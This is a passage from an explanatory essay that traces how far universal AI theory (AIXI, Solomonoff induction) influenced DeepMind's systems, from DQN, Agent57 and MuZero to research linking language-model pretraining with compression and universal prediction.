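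DeepMind's first well-known program, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned from this test. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). DQN estimates how many points each joystick action will eventually lead to, counting later points for slightly less.

The estimates come from a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. The program shrinks the last four frames to 84 by 84 grey pixels and feeds them into the network, which produces an estimate for each available action. DQN usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one in case it turns out to be better. At the start of training every action is random, but after a million frames only 10% are.

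After each action, DQN stores the old screen, the action, the reward and the new screen in a memory of recent experience. It then draws 32 stored steps at random and uses them to improve its estimates. For each step, it calculates a target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward received, $Q(s',a')$ is the network's estimate for action $a'$ on the new screen $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later points. Suppose DQN had estimated that moving left was worth 5. The move earned 1 point, the best estimate on the next screen is 6, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The target is $1+0.99\times6=6.94$, so DQN adjusts the network to raise its estimate slightly from 5 towards 6.94. Over millions of such corrections, information about a reward spreads back to the actions that led to it.

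Experience replay, which trains DQN on old steps drawn at random, helps because consecutive frames are very similar. If DQN learned only from the latest frames while moving left, nearly all its data would come from the left side of the screen. It could then get stuck with a poor strategy, or its estimates could grow out of control.

Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for seven games, except that DQN chose a new action every three frames in *Space Invaders* instead of every four. The game's lasers blink in a way that made them invisible at the four-frame rate. The researchers also changed every gain in score to 1 and every loss to −1 during training. This made it easier to use the same settings everywhere, but it removed the difference between large and small rewards.

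The table shows average scores for the programs, alongside an expert's median score after about two hours of play on each game.

| Game | Best earlier learning program | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| *Enduro* | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| *Pong* | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| *Q\*bert* | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| *Seaquest* | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
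| *Space Invaders* | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the expert on three games and all earlier methods on six. It fell short of an earlier method only on *Space Invaders*, where another team's program scored higher in its best single game. Compared with the expert, DQN did worst in games that need a long-term strategy.

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN's results on 49 games in *Nature*, with Legg and Veness among the co-authors. According to *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DQN outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of the games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%, it scored above 75% on 29 games. In *Breakout*, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks.

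### What DQN shared with universal AI

Outwardly, DQN looks a lot like the agent in Legg's theory. The same learning program learned from rewards what to do in dozens of environments. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, which fits the Legg-Hutter measure, under which an agent also starts afresh in each environment. But DQN fell short of the milestone Legg had suggested in 2011, because it couldn't transfer what it learned from one game to another.

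AIXI and DQN have little in common internally. AIXI weighs every program that could be its environment, while DQN has no model of its environment. It can't predict what would happen if it moved left and then fired. It can only estimate how good moving left is from how well that has tended to turn out. Nothing in its design gives simpler explanations more weight. AIXI also uses its whole history, whereas DQN chooses each action from the last four frames and retains earlier experience only through the changes training has made to its network.

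DQN's ingredients were also older than AIXI or came from elsewhere. It updates its estimates using Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Experience replay comes from work on robots in the early 1990s. Around the same time, a program called TD-Gammon used a neural network and reinforcement learning to play backgammon extremely well. The new element was a much better way to process images. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that DQN appeared a year after AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognising images made deep learning popular. The 2013 paper cites neither Legg nor Hutter.

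Legg's theory may still have encouraged DeepMind to look for one method that would work on every game. A company that wanted only to impress people could have built an excellent *Pong* player much sooner. But Hassabis wanted a general learner too, so the search for a single method doesn't show that the theory was necessary.

### The games DQN couldn't play

DQN scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an explorer has to get past traps to find keys and treasure. In games like this, an agent may need hundreds of actions before it earns its first point. Even if success took only 50 correct choices in a row, a random player with an even chance of getting each one right would succeed about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. Until DQN earns a point, every reward is zero and it has nothing to learn from.

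One remedy is to reward the agent for finding new things. Counting how often it has seen each screen doesn't work, because it rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues at DeepMind used a predictor to estimate a count instead. If $\rho$ is the probability that the predictor gives a screen, and $\rho'$ is the probability it gives the same screen after seeing it once more, the estimated number of earlier visits is

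$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing a screen once more raises its predicted probability from 2% to 3%, that implies about two earlier sightings. A rise from 2% to 2.01% implies about 196. The agent gets a bonus that shrinks as this number grows. With the bonus, it learned within 50 million frames to travel reliably through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, most of which earlier agents had never reached.

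The predictor was a simplified form of context tree switching, which Veness, Ng, Hutter and Michael Bowling had developed from context tree weighting, the prediction method in MC-AIXI. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) confirms that the predictor was responsible for the progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is the best example of a DeepMind game-playing system using a method that came from universal AI researchers. The connection is limited because context tree weighting was already an established method before anyone applied it to AIXI. Bellemare and colleagues chose their predictor because it learned very quickly, even though it was crude compared with the best neural networks for images.

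Agent57, which DeepMind presented in 2020, was the first deep reinforcement learning program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) trained it to follow 32 strategies that gave different weights to novelty and to distant rewards. A separate part of the program learned which strategy was working best. Agent57 measured novelty with neural networks and a memory of recent events, instead of the context trees used in earlier systems.

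DeepMind's engineers also ran into the problem with fixed discount rates that Legg and Hutter had pointed out in 2007. In *Skiing*, a player loses five seconds for each missed gate but gets no score until the end of the run. One DeepMind agent could learn the game with a discount of 0.9999 per step, which means looking about 10,000 steps ahead, but using that discount in every game made learning unstable. Agent57 could choose a different discount for each game and change it during training. Legg and Hutter's solution, a limit on total reward, doesn't specify how a program should learn.

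Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play, to do so on *Skiing*. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues at DeepMind cut the total to 390 million frames, or about 75 days. A person needs far less practice, partly because people already recognize things like ski slopes. The human scores are lower than the best possible ones, so passing them doesn't mean that Agent57 had mastered every game.

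### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Unlike DQN, DeepMind's Go programs relied on planning. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. It looked ahead with a tree search that used two networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate who was winning. DeepMind first trained the move-suggesting network on about 30 million positions from human games.

Silver's team then removed human knowledge one piece at a time. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves, learned by playing against itself, and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil. AlphaZero applied the same approach to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game to search through future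 positions.

MuZero, which followed in 2019, searched using a learned model of the game instead of the game's rules. The model starts from the current position or screen and predicts what matters for choosing an action: the next reward, how good the resulting situation is, and which action looks best. It doesn't have to predict what the next screen will look like. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and also learned the Atari games.

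The table compares these systems with AIXI.

| | AIXI | MC-AIXI | DQN | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the environment | A mixture of all programs | A mixture of context trees | None | The rules, supplied by people | One learned network |
| Preference for simplicity | Shorter programs | Smaller trees | None built in | A mild penalty on large network weights | A mild penalty on large network weights |
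| Planning | All futures up to a limit | Tree search | None | Tree search | Tree search |
| Exploration | Part of planning | Planning and random actions | Random actions | Randomness in search and play | Randomness in search and play |

MuZero looks most like AIXI among DeepMind's systems, since it learns how its environment works and then plans. But it uses a single model, while AIXI uses a mixture of models, and this difference matters most when the agent has to explore. If an agent's only model predicts that an unknown door leads nowhere useful, the agent has no reason to open it, whereas an agent that assigns probability to several possible environments can calculate that opening the door is worth the risk.

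MuZero's results fit this account. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that it had the highest average score of the agents they compared, with 27,469% of the human score on *Beam Rider*. But it beat the human score on only 51 of the 57 games, and on *Venture*, another game that is hard to explore, it did no better than random play. If each game's score is capped at 100% of the human score, MuZero's average falls to about 90% and it comes last, while Agent57 scores 100%. The capped average is closer to the Legg-Hutter measure, which also limits how much an agent can gain from a single environment.

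Silver worked on both MC-AIXI and AlphaGo, and both use Monte Carlo tree search, but the influence ran mostly from Go research to MC-AIXI. He had published on tree search in Go by 2007, and Veness and colleagues cite that work as something their agent could build on. The step from AlphaZero to MuZero can also be explained without AIXI. Most problems outside board games don't come with stated rules, so a company that wanted to solve them needed a program that could learn the rules.

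### Did the methods come from neuroscience?

Hassabis had promised to take ideas from the brain, and in 2017 he defended this approach in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, written with Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick. They thought neuroscience could suggest new algorithms, and could give researchers more confidence in an existing one if the brain used something similar. They treated resemblance to the brain as a guide that engineers could ignore.

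One of their main examples was experience replay in DQN. The hippocampus, the part of the brain that Hassabis had studied for his doctorate, replays recent experiences during sleep and rest. On one theory, this lets the rest of the brain learn from them gradually. Kumaran and Hassabis had already called DQN's replay "neurobiologically inspired" in 2015, and reported that DQN performed much worse without it.

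Long-Ji Lin had developed experience replay for robots by 1993, a year before the best-known experiment on replay in sleeping rats. In their 2013 DQN paper, Mnih and colleagues credit Lin and justify the technique on engineering grounds, without mentioning the brain. DQN also draws isolated steps at random from its memory, while the hippocampus often replays whole sequences.

Still, in his 2010 talk Hassabis had recommended imitating the brain's replay, so he didn't invent the connection after DQN succeeded. Neuroscience most likely made him and his colleagues more willing to try a technique that already existed.

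The links between neuroscience and DeepMind's other methods vary in strength. Convolutional networks descend from a 1980 design based on findings about the visual cortex, though DeepMind took them from other AI researchers. In 2017 DeepMind published a way for a network to learn new games without forgetting old ones. It makes the connections that mattered most for earlier games harder to change, which DeepMind compared with how the brain seems to protect useful connections between neurons. Computer scientists developed temporal difference learning before neuroscientists noticed that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way. AlphaGo owed more to earlier Go programs than to the brain.

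Neuroscience probably influenced DeepMind's methods more than universal AI did, but the largest contributions came from existing work on reinforcement learning, deep learning and game search, along with a great deal of computing power.

### The argument that reward is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind, generalised from this work to propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

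"Reward is enough" starts from the fact that a rich environment makes many abilities useful for a single goal. A squirrel that needs food has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels away. It doesn't need separate goals for vision, movement, memory and social skills. A stranger example in the paper is an agent that earns a reward for every round pebble it collects. It could start by picking up pebbles on a beach. To collect more, it might study the tides, make tools, persuade people to help or set up a company.

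Silver and his co-authors then suggested that a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agent would acquire such abilities in practice. They offered no proof and did not estimate how long this might take. Their main evidence was AlphaZero, which had learned sophisticated strategies for chess openings and piece movement from a reward for winning.

The proposal resembles Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but Silver and his co-authors also predicted how intelligence could be produced. Someone can accept the definition and still think that reinforcement learning from scratch would take millions of years. Agent57 needed 41 years of play to learn one simple skiing game, which gives some idea of the problem.

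Critics objected that the first part of the argument is nearly true by definition. If an ability helps an agent get reward, then an agent that gets the most reward possible will have that ability or something equally good. This doesn't show that any real learning method will find that ability. Evolution produced human intelligence by selecting for reproduction, but few people would conclude that "reproduction is enough" is a useful plan for building AI. The objection is a good one, but researchers could still test the prediction.

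Vamplew and colleagues challenged the use of a single number as the reward in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*, also from 2021. A person may care about health, money and fairness without having a fixed rule for trading one against another. An agent that keeps a separate score for each goal can change its priorities without relearning everything, and they argued that it would also be safer. Silver and his co-authors had already argued that a single reward can combine several goals. That is correct if the designer can specify how to combine them, but this is the hardest part of the job.

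Abel and colleagues, including Singh and Precup themselves, raised a more technical objection in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They proved that some tasks can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot may always turn left or always turn right, but must never mix the two. If both habits earn the maximum reward, then left and right must be equally good at every junction, so a robot that mixes them will earn the maximum too. The problem disappears if the reward can depend on earlier turns. Universal AI allows this, so in one respect Legg and Hutter's older formulation was more general than the one DeepMind's engineers normally used.

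### Silver's case for experience, and his departure

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in April 2025 with *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. By then the leading AI systems learned mainly from human-written text. Silver and Sutton argued that this approach was running out of high-quality data and could not easily produce discoveries beyond what people already knew. They wanted agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of one short conversation at a time.

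The rewards would come from measurements of the world. A health assistant could use its user's heart rate and hours of sleep, and an agent designing materials could use the results of laboratory tests. Users would help decide which measurements mattered, and the agent would adjust if they were unhappy. Silver and Sutton preferred this to asking people to rate an AI's answer before anyone has tried it, because raters may not recognise an idea better than their own.

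Silver and Sutton's main example of progress was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated around 100 million more by trial and error, with software checking each step. The example supports learning from experience, but it also shows how much easier this is in mathematics, where proofs can be checked quickly and reliably and failed attempts harm nobody. The same is true of Go. With a health assistant, it may take years to find out whether advice worked, and repeatedly testing bad advice could harm the user. Silver and Sutton also acknowledged that people would have fewer chances to step in if agents acted on their own for long periods.

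Sutton has since moved further from universal AI. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left Keen, the games programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to start his own lab. He wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises his "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's picture of it will always be a rough approximation that the agent has to keep correcting. AIXI, by contrast, starts with the true environment among its hypotheses, as long as that environment is computable.

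Silver left DeepMind in early 2026 and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that the company aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs and is valued at $5 billion. That includes $1.1 billion raised in April, a European record for a first funding round, according to 中财网's *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室* (2026). Four of the six people who joined as co-founders in September came from DeepMind.

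Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company "anti-LLM", meaning that it rejects the large language models its competitors rely on. Silver has kept ties with Google, however. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that his company will train its systems on Google's cloud computing service.

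## What use did DeepMind have for the theory once language models took over?

OpenAI, not DeepMind, showed how capable large language models could be. These are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Most of them use the Transformer, a network design that researchers elsewhere in Google published in 2017. OpenAI used it for GPT-2, released in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and for GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion. DeepMind's showpiece of 2019 was AlphaStar, a system that had learned to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*.

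### Why DeepMind was slow to scale language models

DeepMind had the researchers and, through Google, the computers to build large language models. But it had bet on agents that learn by acting, and many people there thought a program needs some experience of the world to understand words. Hassabis said in a 2024 interview that he had been surprised by how much language models learned from text alone. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2020 essay that DeepMind expected to invent the parts of a general AI one by one, while OpenAI was willing to bet that a simple method would keep improving as models got larger.

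DeepMind was less late to large language models than it seemed. It trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in the last two months of 2020, about half a year after OpenAI described GPT-3, but didn't announce it for another year. In 2022 its researchers showed that Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, did better with the same amount of computing because it trained on about four times as much text. DeepMind's other priorities had also been worthwhile, since in the meantime it had built AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

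Still, the delay counts against the view that universal AI guided the company, because the theory treats prediction as the core of intelligence. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, and in 2006 Hutter launched a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. The same link between prediction and compression runs through Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues' *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review of DeepMind's theoretical work. Hutter joined DeepMind in 2019, the year of GPT-2. DeepMind bet on games even though few companies had better theoretical reasons to bet on predicting text. However, Hutter's prize counts the size of the decompression program, which favours small, clever programs over enormous networks.

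### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

If a sender and a receiver have the same predictor, the sender can use short codes for symbols the predictor gives a high probability and long codes for those it gives a low one. The ideal code length for a symbol with probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A symbol with probability 1/8 takes three bits, because three binary digits can pick out one of eight equally likely possibilities. If a better predictor gives the same symbol a probability of 1/2, the symbol takes only one bit.

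Arithmetic coding gets very close to this ideal. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each symbol, multiplies the interval's width by that symbol's probability. Three symbols with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave an interval 1/64 wide. The sender transmits a binary fraction inside that interval, which takes about six digits, and the receiver runs the same predictor to work out which symbols produced it. The overhead is less than two bits for the whole message, however long it is.

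Developers train language models to minimise log-loss. This is the average of $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each symbol that actually came next. It is also the average number of bits per symbol needed to compress the text using the model. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes ordinary language model training as training for maximum compression. A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding the letter "e" to a file makes its compressed version three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given "e" a probability of 1/8.

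Solomonoff's predictor is the extreme case. Let $S(x)$ be the probability it gives to the data $x$, and let $q$ be any other computable predictor, with a program $\ell(q)$ bits long. Since $q$ has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$ in Solomonoff's mixture,

$$-\log_2 S(x)\le -\log_2 q(x)+\ell(q)$$

If a 1,000-bit predictor can compress a library to a billion bits, Solomonoff's predictor uses at most 1,000 bits more, and this limit stays the same however large the library is.

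Claude Shannon had already connected probability with code length in 1948. In 2023, Delétang and his co-authors, including Hutter and Veness, added measurements of large models.

### A text model that compresses images

Delétang's team tested Chinchilla on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photographs and recorded speech. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes to fit the model's memory, and turned the photographs into small grey patches with one byte per pixel. Chinchilla's training data consisted of web pages, books and computer code. A few images or sounds might have been encoded as text in that data, but the researchers thought this unlikely.

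The table shows compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. PNG is a standard format for images and FLAC for sound.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Images, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 68.6 |
| PNG | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 61.7 |
| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 60.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
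| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048.0 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures, 43.4% and 16.4%, but these conflict with its results table, which the 2026 review uses. Cutting the data into pieces handicaps ordinary compressors, but Chinchilla also beat them when they could use the whole file.

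The small Transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, made images more than twice as large. So learning to predict text doesn't automatically produce a general predictor. Chinchilla had far more parameters and far more varied training data, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

The last column qualifies these results, because a receiver can't decompress anything without the model. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it makes no sense to send them to save half a gigabyte. At these rates, Chinchilla would have to compress about a terabyte of images before it saved more space than PNG.

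The parameters don't have to be counted if the sender transmits the short training program instead and both sides train the same network on the data as it arrives. This is very slow, but it is consistent with Legg's theorem that a strong predictor can't be simple, because the theorem allows for a short algorithm that gets its complexity from data.

*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, a follow-up study from 2024, found that much smaller networks, with at most 20 million parameters, could beat standard compressors even when the networks' own size was counted. Genewein and colleagues note that these networks did well only on the kinds of data they had trained on. The large models in the earlier study compressed a wide range of data, but neither study found a model that did this and still beat standard compressors with its size counted.

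### Training networks on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to teach a network Solomonoff induction directly. Programs written at random produce each output with exactly the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it. A network that learned to predict these outputs as well as possible would therefore make the same predictions as Solomonoff's method. In effect, the programs would be weighed in advance, during training.

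The researchers had to make this finite for the experiment. They generated random programs in a tiny language with seven instructions, ran each for at most 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the researchers chose instructions in a way that produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that changing the odds like this keeps the predictor universal, provided that every program still has some chance of appearing. Mathematically, this amounts to choosing a different reference machine.

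They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, and measured regret, the extra log-loss compared with a predictor that is given the source of the data. They couldn't calculate the ideal prediction for the random programs, so they used a loose estimate based on the length of the program that generated each sequence. All the networks beat this estimate, and larger ones generally did better. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as one would expect from the theory.

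An easier test used data from random context trees, for which the best possible predictor is known to be context tree weighting, the method MC-AIXI had used. The largest Transformer matched it almost perfectly, although nobody had programmed the method into the network.

Training on random programs made the Transformers slightly more accurate at other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, Transformers failed badly even on the context trees, while context tree weighting works at any length.

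Grau-Moya and his co-authors admit that they can't guarantee their networks are universal. Their results show that training can produce the kind of averaging the theory requires, at least on small problems. The small gain on other tasks is weaker evidence that training on random programs teaches networks anything useful to people. A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but this is extremely unlikely.

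### Moving AIXI's work into the predictor

A predictor still needs a way to choose actions. AIXI chooses them by searching through possible futures, which takes an enormous amount of computation. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues, including Hutter, described Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this search with more prediction.

Like AIXI, Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of possible environments, but it also keeps a weighted mixture of policies, or rules of behaviour, that it might be following. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate and updates its prediction of its own behaviour. A chess player similarly picks a move that leads to positions she usually wins, without calculating ten moves ahead. As her choices improve, she can expect better results from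 later positions.

Genewein and colleagues report a proof that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's over time, on average. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) objects that the proof relies on unjustified assumptions, crediting the point to an earlier paper by Wyeth. It proposes a version in which the agent sometimes acts at random, and proves that this agent eventually comes close to the best possible performance. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also proves results about Self-AIXI, under different assumptions. These results support the idea even if the original proof's assumptions are unjustified. But Self-AIXI still needs an ideal predictor, so it is no easier to run on a computer than AIXI.

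A DeepMind chess experiment shows the same shift in practice. Researchers trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million chess games, using evaluations from the chess program Stockfish. The network then solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles without searching ahead. Memorization can't explain this, because the puzzles were not in the training data. However, Stockfish had searched ahead to produce the evaluations, so the planning still required computation before training.

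### Agents that are part of their environment

AIXI's definition places it outside the world it acts on. The definition also assumes that the environment is computable, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it can't correctly model a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) changes the theory to deal with both problems. Its agent predicts a whole universe, including its own actions.

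The change matters when an agent meets its own copy. Suppose two copies must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. The embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates.

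Many decision theorists reject that reasoning because the choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything. Meulemans and his co-authors defend it partly with Occam's razor. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent that favours simplicity should expect others to resemble it somewhat.

Two agents that predict each other can also get into an endless regress, each modelling the other's model of itself. The researchers avoid this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. No ordinary program can do exactly what the oracle does, so the result improves the theoretical ideal but isn't a practical design.

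The paper's lead authors belong to Paradigms of Intelligence, a separate Google research team. Hutter is the only author listed under Google DeepMind, so the paper is a weak example of DeepMind using the theory. It does show that other people at Google found the theory worth extending.

### The argument that pretraining approximates universal prediction

*From AGI to ASI* appeared in June 2026, and DeepMind revised it in November. In its fourth section, Genewein and colleagues use the theory to argue that current methods might lead to superintelligence, combining the work on prediction with the work on Self-AIXI.

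A network trained on many tasks at once can seem to learn about the current one as it reads, even though its parameters no longer change. Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the network isn't told which coin it is seeing. After three heads, the best forecast gives about an 84% chance of another, because three heads are much more likely from the biased coin. A network that minimises log-loss perfectly has to make this forecast, so its predictions adapt to each new coin.

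In 2020 a DeepMind team including Legg confirmed this on simple problems. They found that networks trained on coin flips matched the exact calculation, and that the networks' internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails.

If the two coins are replaced with every computable process, with more weight on simpler ones, the perfect forecast becomes Solomonoff's. Nobody can train a model on every computable process, but text on the internet comes from a huge variety of them and includes arguments, recipes, proofs and computer programs. Pretraining on that text might therefore be a limited approximation of universal prediction that gets better with scale. And if a good enough predictor can do most of what AIXI does, adding some planning could produce a general agent.

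Genewein and colleagues claim only that this lends "some support" to the conjecture that current methods can go a long way. They call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", and mention that models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

### How well the argument holds up

The weakest step is going from all computable processes to the internet. Solomonoff's method gives a process more weight if it has a short program, whereas pretraining gives it more weight if people post its output more often. A legal notice copied onto a million websites gets a lot of weight in pretraining, however complicated it is.

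Grau-Moya's theorem helps a little, since it allows almost any weights. But it still requires every program to have some chance of appearing, and no collection of human text meets that condition. The theory also doesn't specify the reference machine, and *From AGI to ASI* suggests remedying this by collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources. That is sensible, but the choice of data then determines what the model is good at, and the theory provides no way to choose it.

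A second difficulty is that real networks only approximate the ideal forecast. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much this can matter. Suppose the ideal predictor gives one opening sequence a one-in-a-million chance. An approximation could guess at random for 10,000 symbols after that opening and match the ideal everywhere else. Its average loss would rise by at most a hundredth of a bit, because the opening almost never occurs. But in an environment that always starts that way, it would make 10,000 useless predictions.

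Li and Teng constructed this worst case, so it doesn't show that real models fail this way. They also proved that a small gap from the ideal does little harm on average over environments. Together, these results could help explain why a model does well on most tests but fails at something rare. They also give developers a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks.

Li and Teng's main guarantees require the total gap from the ideal to be finite. Legg's 2006 theorem implies that no computer program can meet this condition over an endless sequence, because for every program there is some simple sequence it can't learn to predict. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg drew a stronger conclusion in 2018, that no computable approximation can have any of the properties that make Solomonoff induction optimal. For real models, the main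 guarantees can therefore cover only sequences of limited length. Li and Teng also extend their analysis to networks trained on limited data, whose total gap may be infinite, but they have to measure the gap in a weaker way.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on digits produced by small programs, and compared each with a rule that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this rule a tenth of its weight can never fall more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the rule, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

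This is good evidence that most of these models weren't behaving like a sensible mixture, at least on these sequences. The evidence against the best ones is weaker. The researchers chose to give the rule a weight of a tenth, and a mixture that gave it less would do what the three best models did, which was to settle at 7 to 13 bits behind over 256 symbols. Some of the loss also came from assigning probability to things other than digits, an understandable mistake for a model trained on text. Zenil and colleagues regard newer systems, including the AI models Fable and Astra, as better candidates because they combine language models with symbolic methods.

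Genewein and colleagues report another failure. If a predictor gives heads a 70% chance and then generates some flips itself, its forecast should still be 70% on average, because those flips contain no new information. Fabian Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically broke this rule. The review responds that the theory predicts ideal behaviour only after perfect training. That is correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any failure can be attributed to imperfect training.

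A model trained to predict can draw false conclusions from its own actions. Suppose it learns from records of doctors who prescribed antibiotics after a test, but the records omit the test. If the model then writes a prescription, it may treat its own words as evidence that the patient has an infection. To avoid this, it has to learn to distinguish actions it observes from actions it chooses, usually by acting and observing what happens.

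The review cites tests in which leading models could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly but didn't play it well. Those results no longer reflect what AI can do. *From AGI to ASI* mentions an AI translating a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. But developers achieved this partly by training models on the results of the models' own actions, so it doesn't show that prediction alone is enough.

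### Explaining a success and causing it

In the fourth section of *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues concede in brackets that modern AI developments are arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". This may be the most important sentence in the section, and it deserves a lot of weight because Hutter and Legg were among the co-authors and had good reason to claim more.

OpenAI had built GPT-3 before DeepMind published any of the papers on compression or random programs. Those papers explain why a method that already worked might work so well. The theorists still deserve some credit for foresight. In 2019 a DeepMind team led by Pedro Ortega explained why a network trained on many tasks should adapt to new ones without changing its parameters, and GPT-3 did this strikingly the following year. But they hadn't predicted that ordinary web text would be varied enough, and DeepMind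 was slow to test whether it was.

The theory may have had more influence at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, said in a 2023 lecture that compression and Kolmogorov complexity had given him a way to think about why learning from unlabelled data should work. He too was looking back after the approach had succeeded, and he was describing only his own motivation.

*From AGI to ASI* compares universal AI with thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a combustion engine. But the comparison also suggests that universal AI could still influence what engineers build, as thermodynamics eventually did. People built steam engines long before they had a good theory of heat, and Rudolf Diesel later used that theory to design a more efficient engine.

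The closest the theory has come to practical advice concerns prompts, the instructions people give a language model. If a model behaves like an ideal predictor, a suitable prompt can get it to do any single task from its training. No prompt can get it to do something entirely outside its training, and usually none can keep it halfway between two tasks, because more evidence pushes it towards one or the other. In those cases a developer has to retrain the model. The result is useful, but developers were retraining models for new tasks long before anyone derived it from the theory.

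It is harder to find a released product that the theory changed. The fourth section of *From AGI to ASI*, where one might expect an example, names none. Chinchilla did change how companies train language models, but its designers found the right balance of model size and training data by training more than 400 models and fitting curves to the results. The chess network and the networks trained on random programs were research projects.

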